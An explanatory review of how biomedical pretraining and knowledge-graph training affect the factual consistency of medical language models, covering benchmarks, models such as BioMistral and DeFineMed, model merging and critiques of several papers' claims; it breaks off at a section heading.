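# Biomedical Pretraining and Knowledge-Graph Fine-Tuning as Ways to Make Language Models More Factually Consistent

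## What factual consistency means and how it is tested in medicine

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text. The review *Large language models in healthcare* lists drafting clinical notes, summarising patients' histories and helping with patient communication among the uses of these programs. They also produce false statements about medicine, as fluently as true ones. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or when the source document does not support it.

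Factual consistency, which hallucinations lack, can mean agreement with established medical knowledge, with a document given to the model, or among the model's own answers. A model can have one of these without the others. Developers have tried to improve factual consistency by adding medical knowledge to the model, either through more training on biomedical text or through training on knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked pairs of concepts.

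### Pretraining, fine-tuning and two kinds of model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, a program hides words in ordinary text, the model guesses them, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right words slightly more likely next time. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the answers. The model learns about medicine because doing so improves its guesses. For example, learning something about what insulin does helps it complete "her blood sugar fell after an injection of ...". Biomedical pretraining is the same process applied to medical papers or notes. Some developers train a new model from scratch, and others start from an existing general model, which is called continued pretraining.

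Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses examples of a specific task, such as questions with their answers. It can work with very little data. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) had only 450 training questions for one of the tests below.

Gu and colleagues worked with encoders, models in the family of Google's BERT. In pretraining, an encoder learns to fill in tokens (words or pieces of words) that have been blanked out of a passage, using the text on both sides of each gap. Its output is a set of numbers that represent the passage. Fine-tuning usually adds a small classifier, so the finished model can mark the drug names in a sentence or choose between yes and no, but it does not write text. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next token from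 the tokens before it. An encoder can mislabel a sentence about warfarin but cannot generate a false one, so a better score for an encoder is at most indirect evidence about false statements in generated text.

### Three senses of factual consistency

*Factual accuracy* means that a model's statements agree with established medical knowledge. *Faithfulness* means that its text agrees with a document in its input, such as a clinical note. *Self-consistency* means that its answers agree when the same question is worded differently.

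Suppose a clinical note reads, "Influenza. Gave amoxicillin to clear the virus." Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. A model that summarises the note as "the patient received amoxicillin to clear an influenza virus" is faithful to the note but medically wrong. A summary that says "the patient received oseltamivir, an antiviral drug for influenza" describes oseltamivir correctly but is unfaithful, because the note doesn't mention that drug. If a model is asked without the note whether amoxicillin clears influenza, in ten different wordings, and answers "yes" each time, it is self-consistent but wrong.

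Researchers have not settled on names for these errors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations. Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, use an older pair of terms: intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones add information that readers cannot verify from it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content as hallucination. These definitions overlap but are not equivalent, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so the claim that a method "reduces hallucination" is hard to evaluate without knowing which errors the researchers counted.

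Faithfulness to sources and medical accuracy can also be unrelated in real systems. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected its AI Overviews, the summaries with citations that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Against criteria written by physicians, the summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy. Summaries that stuck closer to their sources were no more accurate. This result may be partly noise, since the classifier that checked the citations disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, but it is a reason not to infer accuracy from faithfulness, or the reverse.

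Self-consistency is the easiest of the three to put into a formula. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, define it for a single question *x* as

SC(*x*) = 1 − Pr[ G(*pᵢ*(*x*)) ≠ G(*pⱼ*(*x*)) ]

where G(*p*(*x*)) is the answer option that the model picks when the question arrives in prompt format *p*, and *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are two formats drawn at random. If a model picks option A under 70% of the formats and option B under the other 30%, two random draws agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable from 0.8 upwards. Their formats differ in things like the instructions, the worked examples in front of the question and the order of the options, which is a little broader than rewording.

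The formula does not measure whether answers are true, so self-consistency is a poor goal by itself. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images gave the same answer to every question after it was trained only for agreement.

### Triples and UMLS

A knowledge graph is made of triples, each consisting of two concepts and the relation between them, such as (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). The usual notation is (*h*, *r*, *t*), for head, relation and tail. The tail of one triple can be the head of another, such as (type 2 diabetes, can cause, kidney disease), so a program can follow these links from a drug to a complication of the disease it treats. A person can also find a wrong triple in the graph and correct it. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Done with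 UMLS Injection into Language Models* that knowledge in a model's weights is hard to inspect and update.

Most medical knowledge graphs derive from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine first released in 1990. It merges about 190 separately developed vocabularies from hospitals, insurers, librarians and drug databases, including SNOMED CT for clinical terms and RxNorm for drugs. Each concept, or unit of meaning, has one entry that links its names across all the vocabularies, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share an entry. Zeng and colleagues count 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names in a recent release. The full database has many tables, and in papers "UMLS" nearly always means a filtered extract.

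### Questions with a fixed set of answers

MedQA is the most frequently used test in this field. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) collected its questions from medical licensing exams and mock exams. The English set has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Some ask for a single fact, but many describe a patient at length and ask for the most likely cause or the best treatment. For example, a young man has had pain on urination for three days, and his urine shows white blood cells but grows no bacteria in culture. The correct answer among four choices is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing would earn about 25%. The paper's best system scored 36.7% in 2020. By May 2026, the 61 models, large and small, evaluated in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 78%.

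*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) did the same with Indian postgraduate entrance exams. Its 193,155 questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 in MedQA, so more of them test recall than reasoning through a case. Training questions come from mock tests and test questions from the real exams, which limits how many near-copies a model can have seen. Many papers add the medical subjects of MMLU, a general collection of exam questions in fields from law to physics. That subset has 1,089 four-option questions, according to *SEMA-RAG* (2026). All three sets measure factual accuracy only indirectly, because answering a long case correctly requires reasoning as well as facts.

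PubMedQA looks similar in results tables, but it tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from a study's reported findings. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, and removes the conclusion from each abstract. The model reads the rest and answers yes, no or maybe. The test has 500 questions and is scored by accuracy and macro-F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 averages this over the three answers, so the rare "maybe" counts as much as "yes". Answering "yes" every time would give an accuracy of about 55%, and a single human annotator reached 78%.

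The right answer in PubMedQA is whatever one study concluded, which may not be established knowledge. The benchmark therefore tests reading and is closer to a measure of faithfulness than of factual accuracy, though a one-word answer gives little evidence of either. Some researchers withhold the abstract, which turns the task into one of recall or search. Papers do not always report this change prominently, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

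### Tasks on biomedical papers and clinical notes

BLURB, which Gu and colleagues assembled to compare encoders, has 13 datasets in six types of task. A model marks the names of diseases, drugs and genes in a sentence, picks out the parts of a clinical trial, decides whether a sentence reports an interaction between two drugs, rates how similar two sentences are, sorts abstracts by topic, or answers yes-or-no questions, including PubMedQA's. Most tasks are scored with F1. The overall score averages within each type and then across the six types, so the 20 test pairs in the only sentence-similarity dataset determine a sixth of the total. BLURB measures how well a model reads biomedical papers, and only its question-answering part tests any of the three senses of factual consistency. Gu and colleagues left out clinical notes because the language of the notes differs so much from that of journals.

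Other tests use clinical notes, and most of these concern faithfulness. In MedNLI, the model gets a line from a note and a candidate statement, and must say whether the line supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In an example from Lamarche and colleagues, the line reports a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.7 against the patient's usual 0.5, which contradicts the statement that creatinine is normal. Although MedNLI tests faithfulness, it also requires some medical knowledge. To reject "normal cardiac function" for a woman with aortic stenosis, the model must know that aortic stenosis is a narrowed heart valve. Warner and colleagues include MEDEC, where the model finds and corrects errors in notes, and ACI-Bench, where it writes the note itself.

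Scoring a written note is harder than scoring a multiple-choice answer. The older method counts the words that the model's text shares with a reference text. It penalises synonyms and abbreviations, yet the score barely changes when "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain". Warner and colleagues had two other language models judge most of the free text instead.

### Free answers and hallucination tests

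HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, has a model write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and another that subtracts 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. A judge model checks which criteria the reply meets. According to the code documentation in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the total positive points available. A reply that earns 7 of a possible 12 points but also triggers a penalty of 8 scores −1/12.

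This measures factual accuracy in ordinary use more closely than any exam does, but the overall score also reflects other qualities. Only 33% of the criteria concern accuracy, while 39% concern completeness, so a reply can score badly without containing a false sentence. The judge's grades are also open to doubt, because physicians themselves differ considerably. When Agnoli and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 as the judge against 3,000 physician-graded examples, its macro-F1 agreement with physicians was 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 between one physician and another. *GAPS* (2025) also objects that nothing formally ties the criteria to graded medical evidence.

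Most hallucination benchmarks do not directly measure how often a model makes false statements. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a question from PubMedQA with an answer, has it judge whether the answer is a hallucination, and scores the judgments by F1. A language model wrote the false answers. The test therefore measures how well a model spots errors in text it didn't write, and a model could do that well and still make many errors of its own. The labels are also loose, because a true answer can count as a hallucination. One type of hallucination, which makes up 76% of the set, is an answer that misreads the question. The example given is a reply about vitamin C and sepsis that correctly explains what vitamin C does in the body but doesn't answer the question.

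Lamarche and colleagues' MedHal contains about 829,000 statements for the model to label factual or not, some with a source text and some without, so its score mixes faithfulness with factual accuracy. MedHal adapts much of its material from existing datasets, for example by joining a MedMCQA question to a wrong option to make a false statement. Med-HALT, another common benchmark, also includes multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues tested models directly by having physicians read their answers about published hospital cases and mark each hallucination and its risk to the patient. This is slow and expensive, and few researchers do it.

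### What multiple-choice accuracy leaves out

Most of the evidence on medical training is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In Zeng and colleagues' review of work that combines UMLS with language models, 15 of the 25 studies used that format. These tests cost little and are objective, and they have some bearing on factual accuracy because a model without medical knowledge can't do well on them consistently. But recognising the right option among four is easier than writing a correct paragraph, and the score doesn't show what the model would have said without the options.

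Smaller problems can also distort test scores. Warner and colleagues found that some models favour certain answer positions. They also noticed that smaller models and medically fine-tuned ones were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so a strict grading program marks down correct answers. This can bias a comparison between a medical model and its general base model for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge.

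Accuracy does not measure self-consistency. If a model answers questions 1 to 70 of 100 correctly under one wording and questions 31 to 100 correctly under another, its accuracy is 70% both times, although at least 60 of its answers have changed. Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern on Med-HALT, where accuracy moved by less than half a percentage point between prompt formats, but more than half of the questions got a different answer under at least one format. On Med-HALT and a general test of common misconceptions, models had accuracies of 25–30% but were right and stable on only 15–20% of the questions. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), an evaluation of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, rewording left accuracy unchanged but altered 8–23% of the answers. Few papers on medical training include such a check, so most published gains do not show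 whether a doctor and a patient who phrase the same question differently would get the same reply.

Researchers disagree about how to reduce false medical statements from language models. Some favor biomedical pretraining because they expect a model trained on far more medical text to store more medical knowledge in its weights and so make fewer mistakes. Others favor knowledge-graph fine-tuning because they think explicit, curated triples teach the relations among diseases, drugs and symptoms more reliably than ordinary text. A third group thinks a strong general model needs neither if it looks up facts when it receives a question.

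## The case for training on biomedical text

General models learn mostly from web pages, and few web pages are about medicine. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, ran a strict medical filter over a random sample of German web text and kept only 0.89% of the documents. A model trained on such text will see what insulin does many times, but it may see the right treatment for a rare disease only a few times. This gap affects many patients, because rare diseases together affect between 260 and 440 million people. Supporters of biomedical pretraining want models to learn directly from medical text, which is plentiful. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, held over 30 million abstracts when Gu and colleagues wrote, and it grows by more than a million a year.

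Rare words add to the problem. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and any word not in it is split into pieces. BERT's vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and a collection of books. It contains "insulin" but splits "lymphoma" into *l-ym-ph-oma* and "naloxone", which reverses opioid overdoses, into *na-lo-xon-e*. These fragments have no medical meaning, so the model must use some of its capacity to reassemble them. They also make the input longer. Gu and colleagues found that passages about drug interactions averaged 106 tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 76 with one built from PubMed.

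Other reasons are practical. Doll and colleagues point out that data protection rules make it hard for German hospitals to send patient records to a large model on a company's servers, so the hospitals need models that run on their own computers. Those models have to be fairly small, which leaves fewer weights for storing facts. Language is another obstacle. *Multilingual BERT Language Model for Medical Tasks* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 11.35 models per million English speakers on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, compared with 2.30 per million Spanish speakers. Medical text and tools are scarcer still in Romanian.

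The most sweeping recent argument for specialised models comes from Wasi (2026), in *Position*, and it rests on three axioms. The first is that errors cost far more in medicine than in, say, film recommendations. The second is that medical data are scarce and varied. The third is that doctors need to understand a model's output before acting on it, and that models get harder to interpret as they grow and take on more tasks. Wasi then compares the risk from a general model that does *T* tasks with the risk from a specialist that does one:

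R(general) / R(special) = T × (1 − P(general)) / (1 − P(special))

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer. Wasi concludes that general models become untenable as the cost of an error grows, but the formula doesn't support this, because the cost multiplies both risks and cancels out. The factor *T* is also misleading. If a general model is right 90% of the time on ten tasks and a specialist is right 95% of the time on one, the ratio is 20. But a hospital with ten tasks would need ten specialists, which reduces the ratio to 2. That leaves the claim that specialists are more accurate, which Wasi assumes and supports with examples. One example is Meerkat-7B, a small model trained for medical exam questions, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by 12% on licensing exams, though GPT-3.5 is now a weak opponent. Wasi also wants a separate model for each clinical task, such as grading eye disease, which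 differs from training one model on a lot of medical text.

A narrower version of the case is more convincing. If a hospital can only run a model with 7 billion weights, that model can store a limited amount of knowledge, and general pretraining uses most of this capacity for things the hospital doesn't need. Further training on medical text can put some of it to better use. If this is right, the gains should be largest for small models, and for languages and topics that were rare in the base model's original training text.

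### Choosing and filtering the text

The first step is to collect a corpus, the text the model will train on. Gu and colleagues used 14 million PubMed abstracts, or 3.2 billion words, after dropping the very short ones. They also tried adding full articles from PubMed Central, a free archive, which brought the total to 16.8 billion words. The score on their BLURB benchmark fell slightly, from 81.16 to 81.01, and rose to 81.50 only after they extended the training by 60%. They suspect full articles are noisier than abstracts and that a model needs more training time to benefit from them.

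German has no equivalent of PubMed, so Doll and colleagues extracted a medical corpus from the web. They started with the German part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text with 427.7 million German documents. Mixtral-8x7B, a general language model, labelled about 260,000 of these documents by whether they were medical and of high quality. Three people checked 100 of the labels, and Mixtral's F1 against their judgments was 91%. Labelling all the documents this way would have taken a lot of compute, so the team trained a much smaller classifier to imitate Mixtral and ran it on the whole collection. They set a high threshold for accepting a document. In tests, Mixtral had also called 95% of the accepted documents medical, but the classifier missed a fifth of the documents that Mixtral had called medical. The resulting corpus, FineMed-de, has 7.3 million documents and 5.1 billion words.

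No filter of this kind is perfect. Mixtral accepted a page about the health benefits of tiger nuts that linked to a recipe for mango chicken curry, and a listing that ranked an orthopaedic surgeon among the top five in Cologne. Misinformation is a more serious worry for factual accuracy, because a model learns false health claims the same way it learns true ones. Doll and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus inherits some misinformation from the web.

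The kind of medical text also matters. Luo and colleagues started with multilingual BERT, an encoder that Google pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They continued pretraining one version on Dutch hospital notes (63.6 million tokens) and another on Dutch medical Wikipedia pages and drug documents (55.7 million). They then trained both versions to classify, from a patient's notes, whether to recommend an HIV test. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification, the original model scored 0.412, the version trained on encyclopaedic text 0.437 and the version trained on hospital notes 0.469. All three differences were statistically significant. These corpora are tiny by the field's standards, which is encouraging for smaller languages. In Romanian, about 22 million tokens of biomedical text raised the F1 for finding medical terms from 73.5 to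 76.8, while Dutch hospital notes did not help. All of these are reading tasks for encoders, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether such pretraining reduces false statements.

### Hiding words and predicting the next one

The second step is the training itself, and there are two main ways to do it. Encoders use the masked-word objective. The program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of those with a blank marker, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% as they were. The model then estimates the original token at each chosen position, and training minimises the loss

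L(masked) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x̃), summed over the chosen positions *t*

where xₜ is the original token, x̃ is the altered passage, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the program blanks out "opioid" in "naloxone reverses an opioid overdose". If the model gives "opioid" a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

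Predicting a hidden piece of a word is too easy when the other pieces are visible, since a model can fill the gap in *na-lo-␣-e* from spelling alone. Gu and colleagues therefore hid all the pieces of a word together, which raised the BLURB score from 79.62 to 81.16.

Generative models use the next-word objective instead:

L(next) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions *t*

In causal language modeling, the model predicts each token from only the tokens before it, and every token provides a training signal. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

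Both formulas reward the model only for matching the text, so a finding that later studies refuted counts as much as one they confirmed. The hope is that medical papers are right often enough for a model to gain more accurate knowledge as it gets better at predicting them.

The two objectives can also work together. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, trained French and English encoders on biomedical text with the next-word objective, then returned to masked-word training for a short final phase. On eight French tasks, the smaller of their two model sizes averaged an F1 of 56.7 before any biomedical training, 58.9 after masked-word training alone and 61.6 after the combination. In English, the same-size model went from 74.9 to 77.7 with masked-word training alone and 78.0 with the combination. The French base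 model was trained on general web text without biomedical sources, whereas the English one had probably already seen scientific papers. The researchers attribute the larger French gain to this difference, which fits the prediction that training on medical text helps most where the base model has seen little of it.

### From BioBERT to BioMistral

Researchers have disagreed since the first biomedical models about whether to start from an existing general model. BioBERT (2019) continued the pretraining of Google's BERT on PubMed and kept BERT's vocabulary, which breaks up medical words. Gu and colleagues' PubMedBERT (2020) started from random weights, with a vocabulary built from PubMed and no general text. On BLURB, BERT scored 76.11, BioBERT 80.34 and PubMedBERT 81.16. Most of the gain therefore came from using biomedical text, and starting from scratch added a little more. RoBERTa, an encoder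 trained on far more general text than BERT, scored only 76.46, so more general text did not substitute for biomedical text.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether general pretraining helps when the model uses a PubMed vocabulary. They pretrained a model on Wikipedia and books, then on PubMed, and it scored 80.03, lower than the model trained only on PubMed. For encoders in 2020, general text seemed to be a waste of training time. One exception was PubMedQA, where BioBERT beat PubMedBERT by 60.2% to 55.8%, though that test has few training questions and its results vary a lot from run to run.

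Most generative biomedical models were instead built from general models. An exception was BioMedLM, with 2.7 billion weights, which repeated PubMedBERT's approach at a larger scale, using biomedical text alone. But larger models need far more text than PubMed's abstracts can supply, and a model that talks to doctors also needs ordinary language. Starting from a general model provides both. PMC-LLaMA (2023) was made by continuing the pretraining of Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 4.8 million papers from PubMed Central. Later that year, Meditron did the same with the 7- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, using 48.1 billion tokens of PubMed papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) reports that the larger version scored 70.2% on MedQA and came within 5% of GPT-4 on medical benchmarks.

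BioMistral followed in early 2024. Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) took Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, about 1.47 million documents, within a 20-hour limit on a French supercomputer. Their comparison shows how much the starting model matters. With three worked examples in the prompt, PMC-LLaMA 7B scored 27.6% on MedQA and Meditron-7B 34.8%, while the original Mistral model scored 42.3%. BioMistral reached 44.4%. It beat its base model on eight of ten tests, usually by a few points.

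### Forgetting, and merging as a repair

BioMistral scored 37.6% on PubMedQA's yes, no or maybe questions, while its base model scored 72.2%. That drop was enough to pull its average over the ten tests down to 50.3%, below the base model's 51.2%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material changes weights that older skills depended on. Scientific papers contain few examples of someone following an instruction, so further training on papers alone can make a model worse at following instructions.

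BioMistral recovered after fine-tuning on PubMedQA's training questions, scoring 77.5% to the base model's 75.7%. Without that fine-tuning, compressing its weights to 4 bits each, which normally lowers accuracy slightly, raised its PubMedQA score to 61.7% with one method and lowered it to 22.4% with another. These swings suggest that much of the drop came from a fragile preference among the three answers and that the model could still read an abstract. Labrak and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven numbers of yes, no and maybe answers.

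Their remedy was to merge the trained model with the original. Both have the same structure, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a program can combine them without any further training. The method that did best in their comparison is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which Ken Shoemake devised in 1985 for computer animation. It treats each block of weights as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. With *a* as the original's arrow, *b* as the trained model's, θ as the angle between them and *t* as the share given to the trained model, the merged arrow is

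SLERP(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b

In two dimensions, let *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8), two arrows of length 1 about 53° apart. For an equal mix, *t* = 0.5, SLERP gives each arrow the coefficient sin 26.6° / sin 53.1° = 0.559. The result is (0.894, 0.447), which also has length 1. A plain average gives (0.8, 0.4), whose length is only 0.894, because averaging cuts across the arc between the arrows while SLERP moves along it. The difference is much smaller when the models are close together. At 10°, the SLERP coefficients are 0.502 instead of 0.5, and continued pretraining usually turns the weights far less than 53°. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from mixing the two models, whichever method is used.

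The merged BioMistral scored 68.1% on PubMedQA, close to the original model, and 46.6% on MedQA, better than either parent. It averaged 55.4% over the ten tests, while two other merging methods averaged 54.6% and 51.1%. Running both parent models side by side and combining their probabilities gave 54.1%, but takes twice the computing power for every answer. Merging made calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, slightly worse than biomedical pretraining alone. On the French version of the tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.8 points for the original, 13.5 after biomedical pretraining and 14.5 after the SLERP merge.

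Most of these tests are multiple choice, and Labrak and colleagues recommend BioMistral only for research. They also used the health questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. BioMistral scored higher than the other models on these questions, beating GPT-3.5 Turbo by 4%, but the set is small and the results changed with the wording of the prompt.

### DeFineMed: three models trained on German medical text

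Doll and colleagues applied the whole procedure to German in their DeFineMed models, published in April 2026. They wanted to see whether a specialised model with 7 billion weights could compete with a general one more than three times its size. They chose three instruction-tuned models: Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. The number before the B is the approximate size in billions of weights. Each model trained on the FineMed-de corpus twice. For Qwen, this meant 22.1 billion tokens and 64 hours on 64 GPUs.

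Then they merged each trained model with its original by SLERP, in proportions that varied by layer. In the first layers, the attention weights (which decide how tokens draw on one another) came from the original model, and the feed-forward weights (which process each token separately) came from the medical one. In the last layers, it was the other way round.

The main test consisted of three medical subjects from a German version of MMLU and 500 machine-translated MedQA questions. These are the average accuracies in percent:

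| Model | Original | After medical pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The small models gained more than the large one, as expected from the argument about limited storage. Each average has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the two small models' gains of over 6 points are unlikely to be noise, but the large model's 3-point gain could be. Specialisation also roughly halved Qwen's gap to the unspecialised 24B model, from 12.9 points to 6.7. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026), a study of clinical models at successive stages of training, likewise found that medical training narrows the gap to larger general models.

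The remaining gap between the merged Qwen model and the general 24B model varies by test. In anatomy, the merged model scored 65.2% and the general model 66.7%. On the translated MedQA questions, which often describe a patient and ask for a decision, they scored 54.2% and 68.8%. The merged model seems to have learned facts from medical text more readily than it learned to reason through a case.

Doll and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two written answers to each medical question. The merged Qwen model beat the original Qwen in 66% of comparisons. It won 31% against the general 24B model, compared with 9% for the original Qwen. However, the general 24B model beat its own medical version. GPT-4.1-mini may favour answers written in a style like its own, so these results are weaker evidence about factual accuracy than about general quality. Still, they do not support specialising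 the 24B model, even though its medical version had a slightly higher exam score.

### How much of the gain is German?

The DeFineMed models trained on text that was both medical and German, so either the subject or the language could explain their gains. Doll and colleagues tested this by training a second Qwen model on the same amount of German web text without the medical filter, keeping all other settings the same.

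The original Qwen averaged 59.1%, the model trained on unfiltered text 61.7% and the model trained on medical text 64.9%. By this measure, ordinary German text accounts for 2.6 of the 5.8 points gained, or about 45%. After merging, the unfiltered version reached 62.9% and the medical version 65.3%, so 3.9 of the 6.2 points gained would have come without medical filtering, although some of that came from merging itself. The medical filter then adds 2.3 points, not much more than the standard error of either score.

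The averages favor the medical model, but its advantage came largely from anatomy, where it led by almost 10 points after merging. That subject has only 135 questions, so the lead amounts to 13 answers. On MedQA, whose questions are the closest to clinical practice, the unfiltered model did slightly better both before merging (53.2% against 52.6%) and after (54.4% against 54.2%). Doll and colleagues conclude that the medical corpus had a significant impact, but the experiment covers one model, and on MedQA it showed no benefit from medical text beyond the benefit from more German.

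A German hospital still benefits from a model that handles German better, but the improvement in German makes higher medical scores weaker evidence that the model has gained medical knowledge. The English models avoid this problem because their base models already knew English, and BioMistral's gain over its base model on MedQA was correspondingly small, at about 2 points before merging.

### What went wrong in the German answers

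Doll and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check 216 free-text answers from each model for a list of faults. One was hallucination, which they defined as inventing facts, citations or details without a reliable source. Hallucination in this sense is mostly a matter of factual accuracy.

After training and merging, both 7B models hallucinated less, left out fewer important details and repeated themselves less. Contradictions and overconfidence fell sharply. This is the study's most direct evidence that biomedical pretraining reduces false statements, but it depends on one language model's judgment of a few hundred answers, and no doctor checked them. The comparison also includes no model trained on unfiltered German, so better German might explain part of this improvement too.

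The merged Mistral-7B also mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original, which would make it useless in a hospital whatever its exam score. Qwen didn't have this problem. The number of answers with spelling errors fell from 118 to 41 for Qwen but rose from 85 to 125 for Mistral. Both small models became wordier, which Doll and colleagues attribute to the style of the medical corpus. The 24B model showed no significant change in any of the faults.

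Doll and colleagues also tested for forgetting outside medicine. Both small models improved on average across German versions of five general benchmarks. The paper describes this improvement as consistent, but the 24B model's score on grade-school math problems dropped from 65.0% to 53.8% after medical pretraining, and merging brought it back only to 56.9%. They suggest that larger models need different merging settings and that all the models need more instruction training afterwards.

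### MedLLM and the lower limit on size

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.1 billion weights, about a seventieth of the size of BioMistral. They trained it first on 29.5 billion tokens of general text and then on a 3-billion-token corpus chosen for its similarity to medical questions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on each benchmark separately.

During the continued pretraining, the model became much better at predicting text from the new corpus, and its perplexity on held-out text fell from 27.3 to 13.6. The researchers also tested it on three benchmarks at several points over the first 1.26 billion tokens, and its average accuracy rose only from 29.9% to 30.0%. Its accuracy on MedMCQA was 26.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a model of this size can learn medical language but lacks the capacity to store medical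 facts, and that it would do better with facts supplied in the prompt.

MedLLM may have learned few medical facts partly because its corpus contained few. Its developers cut general web text into 2 million passages, ranked these by similarity to the questions in MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA, and kept the top half for each benchmark. Only a small fraction of web text is medical, so most of the passages they kept must be non-medical. The reported total of 3 million different passages is also impossible, because they had only 2 million to select from.

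The claims about MedLLM's final performance also need correcting. The abstract says that MedLLM comes within 2.9 percentage points of a medical 7B model on questions with a supplied text, but the results table shows a gap of 14.7 points on PubMedQA, with 58.2% for MedLLM and 72.9% for PMC-LLaMA. Answering "yes" every time would score about 55%. MedLLM beats every 7B model in the table on MedMCQA, with 34.9%. But the table lists the general Mistral 7B at only 30.2% on MedMCQA and 17.8% on PubMedQA. Labrak and colleagues measured 42.8% and 72.2% for a Mistral 7B model with three worked examples in the prompt, which is higher than MedLLM on both tests.

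## The case for training on knowledge graphs

Pretraining on biomedical text rewards a model for predicting what authors wrote, and authors leave out what they expect their readers to know. A paper on anaemia in dialysis patients seldom explains that diabetes damages the kidneys, so a model has to piece such relations together from many passages that assume the reader knows them. The editors of a knowledge graph write each relation down explicitly, as a triple. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, compare this to a textbook, where students learn the foundations first and then build on them. They argue that models trained on general text mostly learn the surface patterns of a field.

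Supporters also claim that both experts and programs can check a graph, and that a program can test whether a model's reasoning matches it. They argue too that a graph can give rare concepts the same weight as common ones. In PubMed abstracts, concepts such as "human", "mice" and "cancer" crowd out the rest, so Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina (2025), in *BALI*, had to cap their training text at ten sentences per concept. Developers who start from a graph can set the balance directly. Dedhia and colleagues choose the starting concept for each training question with probability proportional to 1/(*f* + 1), where *f* is the number of times they have already used that concept. A concept used nine times is a tenth as likely to be chosen as an unused one.

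There are several ways to train on a graph, and they differ in what the model actually sees. Take an invented graph of four triples:

- (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes)
- (type 2 diabetes, can cause, chronic kidney disease)
- (chronic kidney disease, can cause, anaemia)
- (metformin, is contraindicated in, chronic kidney disease)

The last one means that patients with chronic kidney disease should not take metformin.

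### Triples rewritten as sentences

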